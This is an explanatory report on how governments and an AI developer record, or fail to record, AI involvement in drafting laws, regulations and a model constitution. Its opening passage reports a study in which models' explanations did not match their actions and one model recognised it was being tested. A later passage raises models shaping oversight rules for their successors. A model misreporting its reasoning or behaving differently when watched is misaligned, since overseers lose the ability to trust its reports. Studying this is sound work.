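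The model's answers often did not match what it did when it resumed the task, which gives the water regulator's reviewer another reason not to rely on DraftModel 2's own explanation of its wording. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it went ahead contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the other runs, investigators had the full log but found no point at which the model had considered such harm. The method may also stop working as models improve. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised too often that it was in a simulation.

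AISI and Anthropic dealt with confidentiality by letting a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts and giving a larger group redacted copies. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

Logs are useful only if people can find the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in the company's own testing. The search found three separate incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Staff found that set in August only because they were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incidents as serious.

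Anthropic evidently keeps some logs for at least seven months. But these came largely from tests and training environments, so it is unclear whether an investigator could recover the session that produced a line of production code.

### Claude's part in its own constitution

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave and why, and the company uses it to train its models. In the acknowledgements, Anthropic credits several Claude models with giving feedback on drafts and, in many cases, supplying first-draft text for the human authors.

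This credit distinguishes commenting from drafting, which the kernel's old tag did not, but like the tag, it applies to the whole text. It doesn't identify the models by version, mark the passages they drafted, or show which of their suggestions the authors accepted.

The omission matters more here than in most documents because the models were commenting on rules for training their successors. One of those rules is that Claude should generally prioritize safety, which includes not undermining human oversight, when its aims conflict. A later reviewer who thinks an exception to this rule is too generous would need the successive drafts, and the sessions in which the models worked on them, to find out whether a person argued for the exception or a model proposed it and an author left it in.

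## AI use in legislatures and what drafting histories show

Drafting offices have long kept the successive drafts of laws and the exchanges that led from one draft to the next. Readers of Claude's constitution have no equivalent record for that document. The drafts and exchanges are part of a law's drafting history, the documents produced in making it. In Britain, the government's lawyers keep these papers private, while Parliament publishes a much larger set about what happened to the bill after its introduction. The published set mainly shows what people said about a text already written.

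### What the file contains

Suppose the water regulator's reporting duty had been a clause in a government bill. Officials at the environment department would settle the policy. The department's lawyers would then explain it in written instructions to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, the government's specialist legislative drafters. A drafter would reply with a first version and some questions, such as whether the time limit should run from the first positive test. Drafts and comments would go back and forth until ministers introduced the bill. Members would then debate it, propose amendments and vote.

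| Document | Who keeps it | Public? | What it could show about "confirming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to counsel | Department and drafting office | No | Whether the department asked for the clock to start at confirmation |
| Drafts and comments | Department and drafting office | No | Which draft first had the word, and whether anyone queried it |
| Bill as introduced | Parliament | Yes | That the word was there from the start |
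| Explanatory notes | Department and Parliament | Yes | How the government described the clause |
| Amendments, including failed ones | Parliament | Yes | Who tried to replace the word with "detecting" |
| Debates, in the official report, Hansard | Parliament | Yes | How the minister defended the word |

The instructions and drafts are a law's closest equivalent to a session log. The instructions correspond to the prompt and the drafts to the output, while the department's comments show what it changed or rejected. But these documents count as legal advice to the government, so departments can normally refuse to release them under freedom of information law. Archivists select some for preservation, and these reach the National Archives after about 20 years, though some stay closed for longer.

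Drafters distinguish their own work from the policy behind it. Jessica De Mounteney, the head of the drafting office, told peers that "in the end we do what we are told" and that a bill's policy is not the office's decision, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Consequential amendments* (2025), a transcript of evidence. But her colleague Diggory Bailey told the same committee that even amendments that only adapt older laws to a new one can involve "second-order policy decisions", because there are sometimes two ways to deal with an issue. Before people fell ill, the choice between "confirming" and "detecting" could easily have looked like a second-order decision.

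Some decisions aren't recorded even in the private file. Brecknell, writing in Civil Service World, quotes the Victorian drafter Henry Thring on working with William Gladstone, who would argue his view until they settled the point. Drafters and departments still work through legal points in discussion, which isn't recorded unless somebody writes a note.

The published documents name the people who took each position, not necessarily those who wrote the text, so AI drafting doesn't show up in them. If an MP tables an amendment to replace "confirming" with "detecting", the record shows the MP's name, whether the MP, a clerk, a campaign group or a chatbot wrote it. The minister who opposes the amendment may read out an answer that an official prepared. Parliament needs to know who stands behind a proposal so that others can question that person and voters can judge them, and for that purpose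 it hardly matters who wrote it.

### How courts read the published half

British courts long refused to consult Hansard when interpreting an Act. They changed the rule in 1992 in Pepper v Hart, a tax case about teachers at Malvern College who had sent their sons there for a fifth of the usual fees. The Finance Act 1976 taxed this benefit according to what it cost the school, but did not make clear whether that meant an equal share of all running costs or only the extra cost of one more boy. The extra cost was close to nothing because the school had empty places.

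In 1976 a Treasury minister had told the committee examining the bill that the cost in such a case would be very small. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read that answer and decided for the teachers. It held that courts may use parliamentary material if three conditions hold:

- The Act is ambiguous or obscure, or its literal meaning leads to an absurdity.
- The material is a statement by a minister or another promoter of the bill, together with anything needed to understand it.
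- The statement is clear.

"Confirming contamination" might well meet the ambiguity condition, since it could mean getting a first positive result or getting a second one from a repeat test. If the minister had told a committee that the 72 hours began after the second positive test, the utility's lawyers could rely on that statement to defend the eleven-day wait.

The court would probably treat the minister's answer the same way if an AI system had written it. The answer has weight because a minister gave it in Parliament, where members could challenge it before they voted. Private drafts don't have that weight, because the members who passed the bill never saw them. A court therefore works from the published record, but anyone investigating how the word got into the Act needs the records the government keeps private.

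Judges have since applied the conditions strictly. Critics of the rule object that a minister speaks for the government, not Parliament. AI drafting adds another reason for care, because an official who writes a minister's answer normally knows what the department decided, while a model asked to explain the clause might add a plausible second test that nobody had decided on, and the minister might read it out.

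### What Westminster has disclosed

In *The silent coup*, published on 9 April, Dunn (2026) cited unnamed officials who work on AI in government as saying that an act of Parliament already contained text from a large language model. A year earlier, the officials had seen a news story about plans in the United Arab Emirates to write laws with AI. One recalled being tempted to reply, "We got there first", but they decided not to publicise what had happened. The article does not identify the act or the passage, so readers cannot look up the text and ask who checked it.

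From 10 April, one department after another was asked in written questions whether it had used AI to help draft legislation or policy in the previous 12 months. The Cabinet Office's answer was the most important because the drafting office is part of it. Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, first replied on 29 April that there had not been time to answer before the parliamentary session ended. When asked again in May, Thomas-Symonds said that officials most commonly use AI to check, critique and otherwise interrogate drafts, and that a lead human drafter remains responsible for producing each one.

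The answer is compatible with Dunn's report because "most commonly" allows for less common uses, including writing. Like the kernel's rule on sign-offs, the rule about the lead drafter establishes who is answerable but not what the AI did. The answer includes no number of bills and no mention of a record of use.

Other departments described slightly different uses. Dearden (2026), in *Department for Business and Trade*, said that AI tools helped produce initial drafts and that human review was mandatory, but did not specify whether these included drafts of legislation. Richards (2026), in *Ministry of Justice*, listed brainstorming and "clarifying drafting" among the uses in policy work. Narayan (2026), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, said that ministers had not used AI to draft legislation. Drafting legislation is the job of officials and lawyers, so this leaves open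 whether AI was used.

The official record of these answers also shows which ministers used a sentence and when, but not who wrote it. The sentence about checking, critiquing and interrogating drafts appeared under other ministers' names three weeks before the Cabinet Office used it. Murray (2026), in *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, and McNeill (2026), in *Scotland Office*, gave it almost word for word on 28 April. Stevens (2026), in *Wales Office*, had given a version on 27 April that added research to the list of uses. Presumably somebody wrote the sentence once and circulated it.

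For backbench bills and amendments, individual members instead get drafting help from officials in the House of Commons Public Bill Office, who have Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Answering for the House of Commons Commission on 22 April, Smith (2026) said in *Legislative Drafting* that "No record is kept of whether or when Copilot is used." The member takes responsibility for the text by presenting or tabling it. Smith (2025), in *House of Commons*, had said much the same about officials' general use of Copilot the previous November, so the lack of records was already known before the April question.

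If a clerk had used Copilot on the amendment that put "confirming" into the water bill, a reviewer would find the member's name, the date and the vote. The clerk might remember the session, and the chat might remain in the clerk's account for a time, but nobody would have filed the chat with the amendment or noted that it existed.

The Commons does keep other records about AI. Davies (2026), the Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, describes an evaluation plan in which digital staff, users and managers answer set questions about each project. The House will also use the plan to review earlier projects. Such an evaluation could show that a drafting tool tends to make a certain mistake, but a reviewer would still not know which amendments the tool had been used on.

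AI can also influence legislation before anyone starts to draft. In *Government Departments*, Hermer (2026) said the government expects all departments to use a tool, built by the Cabinet Office and No. 10, that finds duties to report or consult in existing laws. Ministers want to identify the disproportionate duties. In a later answer, Hermer explained that the tool does not indicate whether a duty is useful, so people have to judge that. But a duty that the tool misses may never come up for review. If Parliament later repeals some reporting duties, the repealing bill will list them without showing how the department identified them.

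### Drafting offices in Washington and Canberra

Congressional staff and outside groups now send drafts written by Claude and ChatGPT to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers prepare bills for members of the US House of Representatives, and they don't always disclose the AI use. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews about this with eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. One person who has advised the office said its lawyers spend longer repairing these drafts than they would spend writing the bills from scratch.

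Spotting the mistakes takes experience, and the average experience of the office's attorneys has fallen by 22% since the 116th Congress, which ended in January 2021. Fifty-eight percent of them have served for less than ten years.

The repairs would interest a later reviewer, because comparing the incoming draft with the lawyers' version would show what people changed. That comparison happens out of public view. In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), the office prepared 30,494 bills and members introduced 10,564. Almost 20,000 drafts therefore never entered the public history, and each introduced bill entered it only in its finished form.

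AI writes some amendments from the start. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Republican aide who uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. It also notes that Congress has no rule like that of some universities, which let students use AI for research but not to write from scratch.

Australia's federal drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, makes a more general disclosure. Its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2026) publicly sets out its approach to AI, which it is trialling. The office reviewed the statement in May 2026 and plans to review it again by the end of February 2027. A reviewer of an Australian act could check the version in force when the act was drafted to find out how drafters were allowed to use AI, much as a reviewer of an unlabelled commit would look up the project's policy. Only the drafting file could show whether they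 used it on a particular bill.

*Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the UK Parliament, and the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson. Fox wants rules on what officials declare, when and how. Bryson asks for systems that can show "who did what, when". Institution-wide statements and assurances about human responsibility fall well short of Bryson's standard.

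### Estimating AI use from the words

Without declarations, people have started to guess from style whether AI was used. According to Dunn, some MPs play "ChatGPT bingo", listening in debates for phrases that chatbots often use. One is "I rise to speak", which is common in the US Congress and which ChatGPT adds when asked for a political speech.

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) tried a more systematic method on texts from the British and Swedish parliaments. For each country they chose 1,400 texts from 2014 to 2020, before members had chatbots. Google's Gemini summarised each one, and a model then wrote a new text from the summary alone, as it might for a busy politician who supplied only a few key points. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, and the British set had 700 by Gemini and 700 by OpenAI's GPT-5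 mini.

The researchers trained a detector on these pairs. It gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a weight, positive if it was more common in the AI versions and negative if it was more common in the human ones, and adds up the weights. People tended to write "UK", for example, while the models tended to write "United Kingdom". The British detector correctly classified 95% of the paragraphs held back from training.

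The researchers then applied it to 4,209 British texts from January 2021 to April 2026. In the whole-text test, they gave each text one score. In the paragraph test, they scored every paragraph of reasonable length, set aside those scoring too close to zero, and flagged the text if at least one remaining paragraph looked AI-written. The last column of the table shows how far each year's figure from the paragraph test exceeds those for 2022 and 2021.

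| Year | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged | Excess over 2022 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | – |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | – |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 0.9 to 2.1 points |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2.6 to 3.7 points |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 4.6 to 5.7 points |
| 2026, to 29 April | 2.12% | 15.45% | 11.9 to 13.1 points |

Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that AI-assisted texts rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 15.0% in 2026, slightly below the paper's own figure. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it could have contributed to at most the last few weeks of that year's texts, and nearly all of the 3.5% must be error. The 2021 figure is also error, and Suvanto and colleagues treat it as such. The 2021 and 2022 figures differ by only about nine texts, which could easily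 be chance.

A rise of about 12 or 13 percentage points remains after this correction. AI use in these texts apparently rose from almost nothing to about one in eight. That level is lower than the headline figure, but the rise is steeper. The increase in 2023 is too small to distinguish from noise.

The correction affects the other headline figure more. The university describes 243 British texts as containing AI-assisted content, and the published rates imply that about 45 of them date from 2021 and 2022. If the detector continued to flag about 3% of human-written texts, about 120 of the 243, or roughly half, would be false alarms. The flags from 2026 are more reliable, but about one in five would still be wrong.

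The paragraph test, which produced the 243 and the 15%, wrongly flagged about 18 texts from 2021. Both universities stress in their press releases that the detector made only one mistake on that year's texts, but that was in the whole-text test. The paragraph test makes more mistakes because each paragraph is another chance to make one. If the detector misjudged one human paragraph in 400, it would flag about 3% of texts with 12 paragraphs and nearly 6% of texts with 24. Suvanto and colleagues found that a stricter threshold would bring the errors close to zero while still classifying about 90% of the British texts from 2021. Yearly figures at that threshold would be a better test of the rise.

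The detector also misses some AI text. In one example, the researchers replaced a few words of an AI-written paragraph with synonyms, and its score fell from about 13.6 to 2.94. They note that the detector would still label it as AI-written. But the paragraph test ignored British paragraphs that scored below 5, so the edit would have removed it from the yearly count.

The Swedish evidence is stronger than the British. In the whole-text test, the share of Swedish motions flagged rose from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session, which was one motion flagged by mistake, to 6.47% in 2025–26. The paragraph test flagged 9.43% in the latest session. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* gives this as about 300 of some 3,000 motions. In Britain, the whole-text test flagged only about seven texts from 2026, so most of the evidence there comes from isolated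 paragraphs.

The researchers searched both sets of texts for words such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model" and read every match. No text disclosed AI use. In non-binding guidelines, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global organisation, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version.

The British texts are written statements from Hansard, according to the paper's description of its data, although the paper and both press releases call them "motions". Ministers normally use these statements to tell Parliament about decisions and events, and their departments help prepare them. That affects who should have disclosed AI use. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, points out that the government's guidance on being open about AI does not cover MPs. But the guidance does cover officials, so if they used AI to write these statements, the missing labels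 are harder to excuse.

A Swedish motion asks parliament to decide something, and a British written statement reports what the government has done or plans to do, so neither is law. The study is evidence that AI-written language now passes through parliaments without a label, but it didn't examine bills or acts.

### A law from ChatGPT in Porto Alegre

AI-written text became law in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in 2023. In June that year a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, submitted a bill to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously. Rosário did not disclose that ChatGPT had drafted it until a week after it became law, six months after he submitted it. *Is AI becoming democracy’s little helper?*, an opinion piece from Unbias the News, calls the bill the world's first to be drafted entirely by AI.

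Council members did not learn of ChatGPT's part in the bill from the official file. They saw it as Rosário's bill, and it was, in the sense that matters to a legislature. Rosário chose the problem, proposed the bill and answered for it, and the council made it law. The file could show who proposed the bill and who voted for it, but not what Rosário had asked ChatGPT for or which provisions the chatbot had added without being asked.

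Suppose the law had set a deadline for replacing a stolen meter, and the city later wanted to know why it was so short. A reviewer would look in the file for the sponsoring councillor's reasons. Those reasons would be a fair guide to what he wanted if he had asked for that deadline himself. But if the model had supplied both the deadline and the reasons, the file would contain an explanation for a choice that no person had made.

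The case is well known because Rosário wanted to talk about it. The officials in Dunn's account had an AI-written line in their law earlier than most countries but preferred to keep quiet. Unbias the News observes that some lawmakers disclose AI use to look innovative while others avoid the subject, so the published cases probably overrepresent people who were proud of using AI. There is little research to compare with these cases, and Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of AI*, describes AI in legislatures as underexplored.

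### New Zealand's explanatory notes

The Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts New Zealand's laws, tested AI on explanatory notes, which accompany bills and summarise what each clause is meant to do. These notes are hard to write for amendment bills, which may consist of instructions such as "in section 14, replace 'detecting' with 'confirming'", because the drafter has to work out what each change does to the existing act.

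The trial was part of a six-month research programme in which, according to Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, the office worked with five companies on five prototypes. Catalyst, a technology company, built the one for explanatory notes. Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, describes how it worked in a case study that was itself written with AI help:

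1. Ordinary software, not a language model, took the amendment bill and the existing act apart. This was possible because New Zealand stores its legislation in a machine-readable form.
2. A language model wrote a summary of each change, following prompts that the team had designed.
3. The drafter could ask for another summary, adjust the text and take it away to work on.

The team preferred models it could host in New Zealand, to protect the data. Catalyst also trained a smaller model further on examples of New Zealand legislation.

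The summaries were much more accurate when the model received small sections than when it had to break down a whole bill. Larger models generally wrote better drafts, but they cost more to run and their mistakes were harder to catch. The office did not measure whether the tool saved time, though its deputy chief executive for digital services, Andy Neale, suggested that halving the time needed for a note would count as success.

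A person had to review every draft, and the tool could not issue a note itself. The finding about larger models shows why that safeguard may weaken as the drafts improve. Reviewers stay alert when the text is clumsy, but they may miss one fluent, slightly wrong sentence among forty that are right.

Apolitical's account describes the prompts, the safeguards and the review, but it mentions no log of the model's drafts or of drafters' changes to them. A log matters little for a prototype. However, the questions the office left for the next phase cover the size of the model, the quality to aim for, the tool's place in the production process and how to involve specialists in writing the prompts, but not record-keeping. The office has published a report on the trial and released the code, so outsiders can study how the tool works, though not how a drafter used it on a given bill.

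An explanatory note can matter long after the bill has passed because courts read it. British courts can use it more readily than a minister's speech. In a 2002 case about support for asylum seekers, Lord Steyn wrote that judges may use explanatory notes to understand an act's setting and the problem it addresses, even if the wording is not ambiguous. He added that they may not treat the government's wishes about the scope of the words as the will of Parliament. New Zealand's courts also consult the notes to help determine a provision's purpose.

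Suppose the model summarised the change to section 14 as follows: "This amendment clarifies that the reporting period begins once a second test has verified contamination." There is no second test in the amendment. The model took it from a common meaning of "confirming", and the drafter, short of time, accepts the sentence. Members vote on the clauses and not on the note, so nobody has occasion to amend it. Five years later, a judge deciding when the 72 hours began finds an official document, published with the bill, that puts the start at the second test, which favours the utility.

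The judge might give the note little weight, particularly if the section was plainly meant to get warnings out quickly. But without the drafts, neither side could show whether the second test was the department's policy or the model's addition. The same risk arises in Britain, where a government tool called Lex can generate explanatory notes on bills, according to UKAuthority.

Drafting offices could close most of this gap with little extra work, since they already keep instructions and drafts for the clauses themselves. For each note, they would also need to save the material the model received, the summary it produced, the drafter's edits and the name of whoever approved the result. They could keep these records as confidential as the rest of the file. An inquiry with the power to see them could then find out where the second test came from, even if the court that relied on the note could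 not.

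## US federal regulations and the records law that covers prompts

US federal agencies publish their rules with a preamble, which describes the problem, answers comments from the public and gives the agency's reasons. Preambles serve much the same purpose as New Zealand's explanatory notes, but a court can strike down a rule if the agency's reasons are inadequate. A staff member at the Department of Transportation recalled that a presenter at a demonstration in December 2025 told staff that most of what goes into preambles is "word salad". The plan was to have Google's Gemini write that material.

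### The Transportation Department's plan

ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members. More than 100 employees attended the demonstration, including senior lawyers and staff from the offices that write rules. One attendee recalled hearing that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini. It produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule and asks for comments. One staff member recalled that the text of the rule itself seemed to be missing.

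Given that omission, the 80% to 90% may refer mostly to preamble text. Preambles are usually much longer than the rules they explain, so a tool could write nine-tenths of the words in a notice without deciding what the rule requires.

In January the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. The department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, according to a staff member briefed on it. ProPublica did not identify the rule, which was unpublished at the time, so someone reading a new aviation rule cannot tell from ProPublica's report whether it is the same rule.

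The main argument for the plan is speed. A complex rule can take months or years to write, and supporters think AI can take over the routine parts. The department also has fewer people to do the work, with a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump returned to office. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the administration as working against its own ambitious regulatory goals by cutting staff, and describes AI as its way of pursuing those goals with fewer people.

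Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the plan especially problematic because so many subject experts had left, and they are the people most likely to spot a plausible-looking mistake. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the department, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

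It is unclear how far the department has gone in using AI to draft rules. Zerzan called it the first agency fully able to do so, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one told ProPublica it was "very much a marketing thing".

An earlier, more ambitious version of the idea came in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* notes that DOGE's presentation left all the decisions to agencies' policy and legal teams, with the tool drafting documents for attorneys to edit. But according to Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, the proposal allowed 12 minutes for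 a person to review each AI-generated deregulatory proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, which works out to under seven minutes for 40,000 comments.

### What a reviewing court can see

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious. The leading case on what that means, known as State Farm, also involved the Transportation Department. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the department's repeal of a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags, because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court described four kinds of failure:

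- relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider;
- ignoring an important aspect of the problem;
- giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence;
- giving an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of opinion.

Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, argue that language models are prone to much the same failures. A model may invent a fact, lose track of evidence in a very long file or agree with a mistaken premise in its prompt. They conclude that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it validated the outputs and why it considers them reliable. Courts already require similar explanations when an agency bases a rule on a mathematical model.

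Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, think a court is unlikely to examine how an agency used AI if the rule rests on evidence, responds to significant comments and gives coherent reasons. The exception is when something outside the rule suggests that the agency relied on AI too heavily. If the rule fails those tests, the court will strike it down whether or not AI was involved.

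The case for explaining an AI model probably depends on what the model did. When a mathematical model predicts that a rule will prevent 50 deaths a year, the prediction is evidence, and nobody can test it without knowing the model's assumptions. The same is true when an agency uses a language model to sort 40,000 comments and concludes from the output that few people objected. But a judge can assess a paragraph of argument by reading it and checking its sources, so the case for explaining the model is weaker when it only drafted the prose.

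Agencies must also disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule, including data and assumptions, in time for the public to comment on it. This duty has a similar limit, since an AI estimate of a rule's costs would seem to qualify but a prompt asking for a clearer second paragraph would not. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, accepts that the duty may not cover every use of AI.

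The court reviews the agency's decision using the administrative record, a file that the agency assembles itself and that courts normally presume is complete. It contains the studies, data and public comments that the agency considered. Agencies generally leave out internal drafts and memos because these show officials' deliberations rather than the agency's official grounds, and an agency would probably leave out a rule-writer's chatbot session for the same reason. Challengers can obtain material outside the record only in unusual cases, such as when they have strong evidence of bad faith.

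One such case reached the Supreme Court in 2019. The Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, calling it contrived, after internal material showed that the department had wanted the question before it came up with that reason. Prompts could be unusually direct evidence that a decision came before its justification. An official may well ask a chatbot to justify a decision already made, even if they would never write that request to a colleague. Such a prompt would not prove the rule unlawful, since officials often ask staff to set out the case for a policy that ministers or agency heads already favour, but it would give a judge a reason to examine the stated reason more closely.

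### Lawsuits in which AI became an issue

Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions linked to AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). In the clearest example so far, the judge applied the same Act to conditions on grants rather than to a regulation.

In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began requiring recipients of teenage pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its notices cited seven articles in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) recounts that a lawyer for the plaintiffs found that two of them seemed not to exist and three had not appeared in the journals named. The lawyer also found the real articles that HHS might have meant. HHS had cited one for a claim about adolescents' decisions, but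 it was about infection rates among adults with multiple partners.

On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He found the changes likely to be arbitrary and capricious and issued a preliminary injunction, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). The case was still open at the start of September.

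The judge inferred AI use from the text, as did the researchers who ran a detector on parliamentary texts. But the ruling does not depend on that inference, because an agency that cites a study nobody can find has failed to support its policy, whether a model or a person made the study up. This is much what Jones and Ünel would predict.

HHS had conceded in one notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, yet the law reserves three-quarters of the grant money for programmes that have already proved effective. If an official asked the model for studies to support a requirement that the department had already chosen, the fault began with the request, but if the official asked for a neutral survey of the evidence and the model invented sources, the fault was in the checking. The published notices look the same in both cases, whereas a log of the drafting session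 would show what the official asked for.

In another dispute over grants, a lawsuit revealed the prompts that DOGE staff had given ChatGPT. The staff asked it whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities counted as diversity programmes, which the administration wanted to stop funding, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports that Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned at a panel that officials could filter out unwelcome public comments just as easily. The final rule might then state that the agency had considered every comment, and only the prompt would show that it had not.

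### What Governing for Impact asked, and what OPM published

Governing for Impact tried to get such information without a lawsuit. In 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets employment rules for the civil service, proposed letting agencies move staff who influence policy into Schedule Policy/Career, a category that would make them easier to dismiss. Governing for Impact's comment on the proposal listed questions about AI, which Ascher later published. The table groups them by which of the reviewer's five questions they would help answer.

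| What Governing for Impact asked OPM to disclose | What it would help a reviewer find out |
|---|---|
| Whether and how OPM used AI, which product, and how OPM selected it | Which system was involved (question 1) |
| The prompts or other inputs | What people told the system (question 2) |
| The outputs, and how staff used them | Which passages came from AI, and what people changed (questions 1 and 3) |
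| Quality control and validation by staff | Who checked the result, and how (question 4) |
| Whether people outside the agency developed, modified, provided or used the AI | Who else had a part in the work |
| How OPM procured the product, any fine-tuning, and the training data | How far to trust the tool |
| Steps to comply with data security and privacy requirements | Whether OPM handled the material lawfully |

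The list leaves out only the fifth question, who approved the text and on what grounds, which a published rule normally answers.

Ascher argued that even if the law did not require OPM to disclose all this, the agency probably had to give a reasoned response to the request. The final rule came out on 6 February 2026. OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) reports 40,500 public comments, about 94% of them opposed, and states that OPM "reviewed and analyzed" them. Its digest of the comments does not explain how and does not mention AI. The digest adds that OPM left several comments unanswered because they were vague, incomplete or beyond the scope of the rule, but it does not list them, so it does not show whether the request about AI was among them.

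OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had told Government Executive (2025) that "we do not need to hand read 40,000 comments" on a new rule and called this an obvious use for AI. The number is close to the total for this rule, but Kupor also said that OPM was barely using AI at the time. His remarks show that he wanted to use AI to read comments, but they don't establish whether OPM did so for this rule.

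Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that often challenges the Trump administration, requested the same rule's AI inputs and outputs under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). OPM received and acknowledged the request on 30 June 2025. The government admitted in its 30 January filing in *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026) that OPM had sent nothing further by the time Democracy Forward sued. OPM published the rule one week after that filing.

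### Are prompts protected deliberation?

The same lawsuit covers a request to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), where DOGE staff had worked on an AI tool called SweetREX. According to FedScoop, documents that Democracy Forward obtained include a presentation on how the tool would analyse all of HUD's regulations. But Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that HUD withheld over 100 documents on the use of AI to find regulations to change or eliminate. HUD claimed that the deliberative process privilege protected prompts and "deliberative AI input".

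This privilege lets agencies withhold opinions, advice and drafts written before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly to each other. Harper objects that HUD had no apparent precedent for applying it to AI and that agencies could hide nearly every policy if they widely made the same claim. The objection is stronger for a model's outputs than for prompts, because the risk of publication might make officials less frank in their prompts but has no such effect on the model. An agency could still argue that the answer reveals what the official asked.

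According to Reason's *Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026), which excerpts an article by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg, no court had yet published a decision on officials' chatbot exchanges under FOIA or a state records law. Agencies have reached different answers. The Texas Department of Transportation released many of its employees' conversations with ChatGPT. In Washington state, records requests revealed that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham, asking the state for money for a Native American tribe, was copied word for word from ChatGPT. According to Democracy Forward's website, records from the federal Department of Veterans Affairs confirm that it used AI to repeal guidance documents.

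The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) compares prompts to the names of the people who help make a policy, which the public is entitled to know. Under FOIA, the deliberative process privilege no longer applies to records that are at least 25 years old, so it would not stop a later reviewer from seeing the prompts if someone has kept them that long.

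### The National Archives memo, step by step

The Federal Records Act determines whether an agency has to keep its AI prompts. It requires agencies to document their decisions and lets them destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026, explains how the Act applies to prompts, outputs and logs.

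Recorded information counts as a federal record only if an agency made or received it in connection with public business and preserved it, or has reason to, as evidence of the agency's activities or for the information in it. Using an AI platform does not create a record "in and of itself". Agencies should consider whether they used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, shared it, integrated it into their systems, control it, or need it for a business or legal purpose. The Archives doesn't rank these factors and leaves the decision mainly to each agency.

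An agency has not necessarily "received" text that stays on a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. That changes if someone downloads the text, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes. If two employees had identical exchanges with a chatbot, and only one saved a copy on the agency's server, only that employee would have created a record. The memo does not define an agency system, which could matter at the Transportation Department because it has its own version of Gemini.

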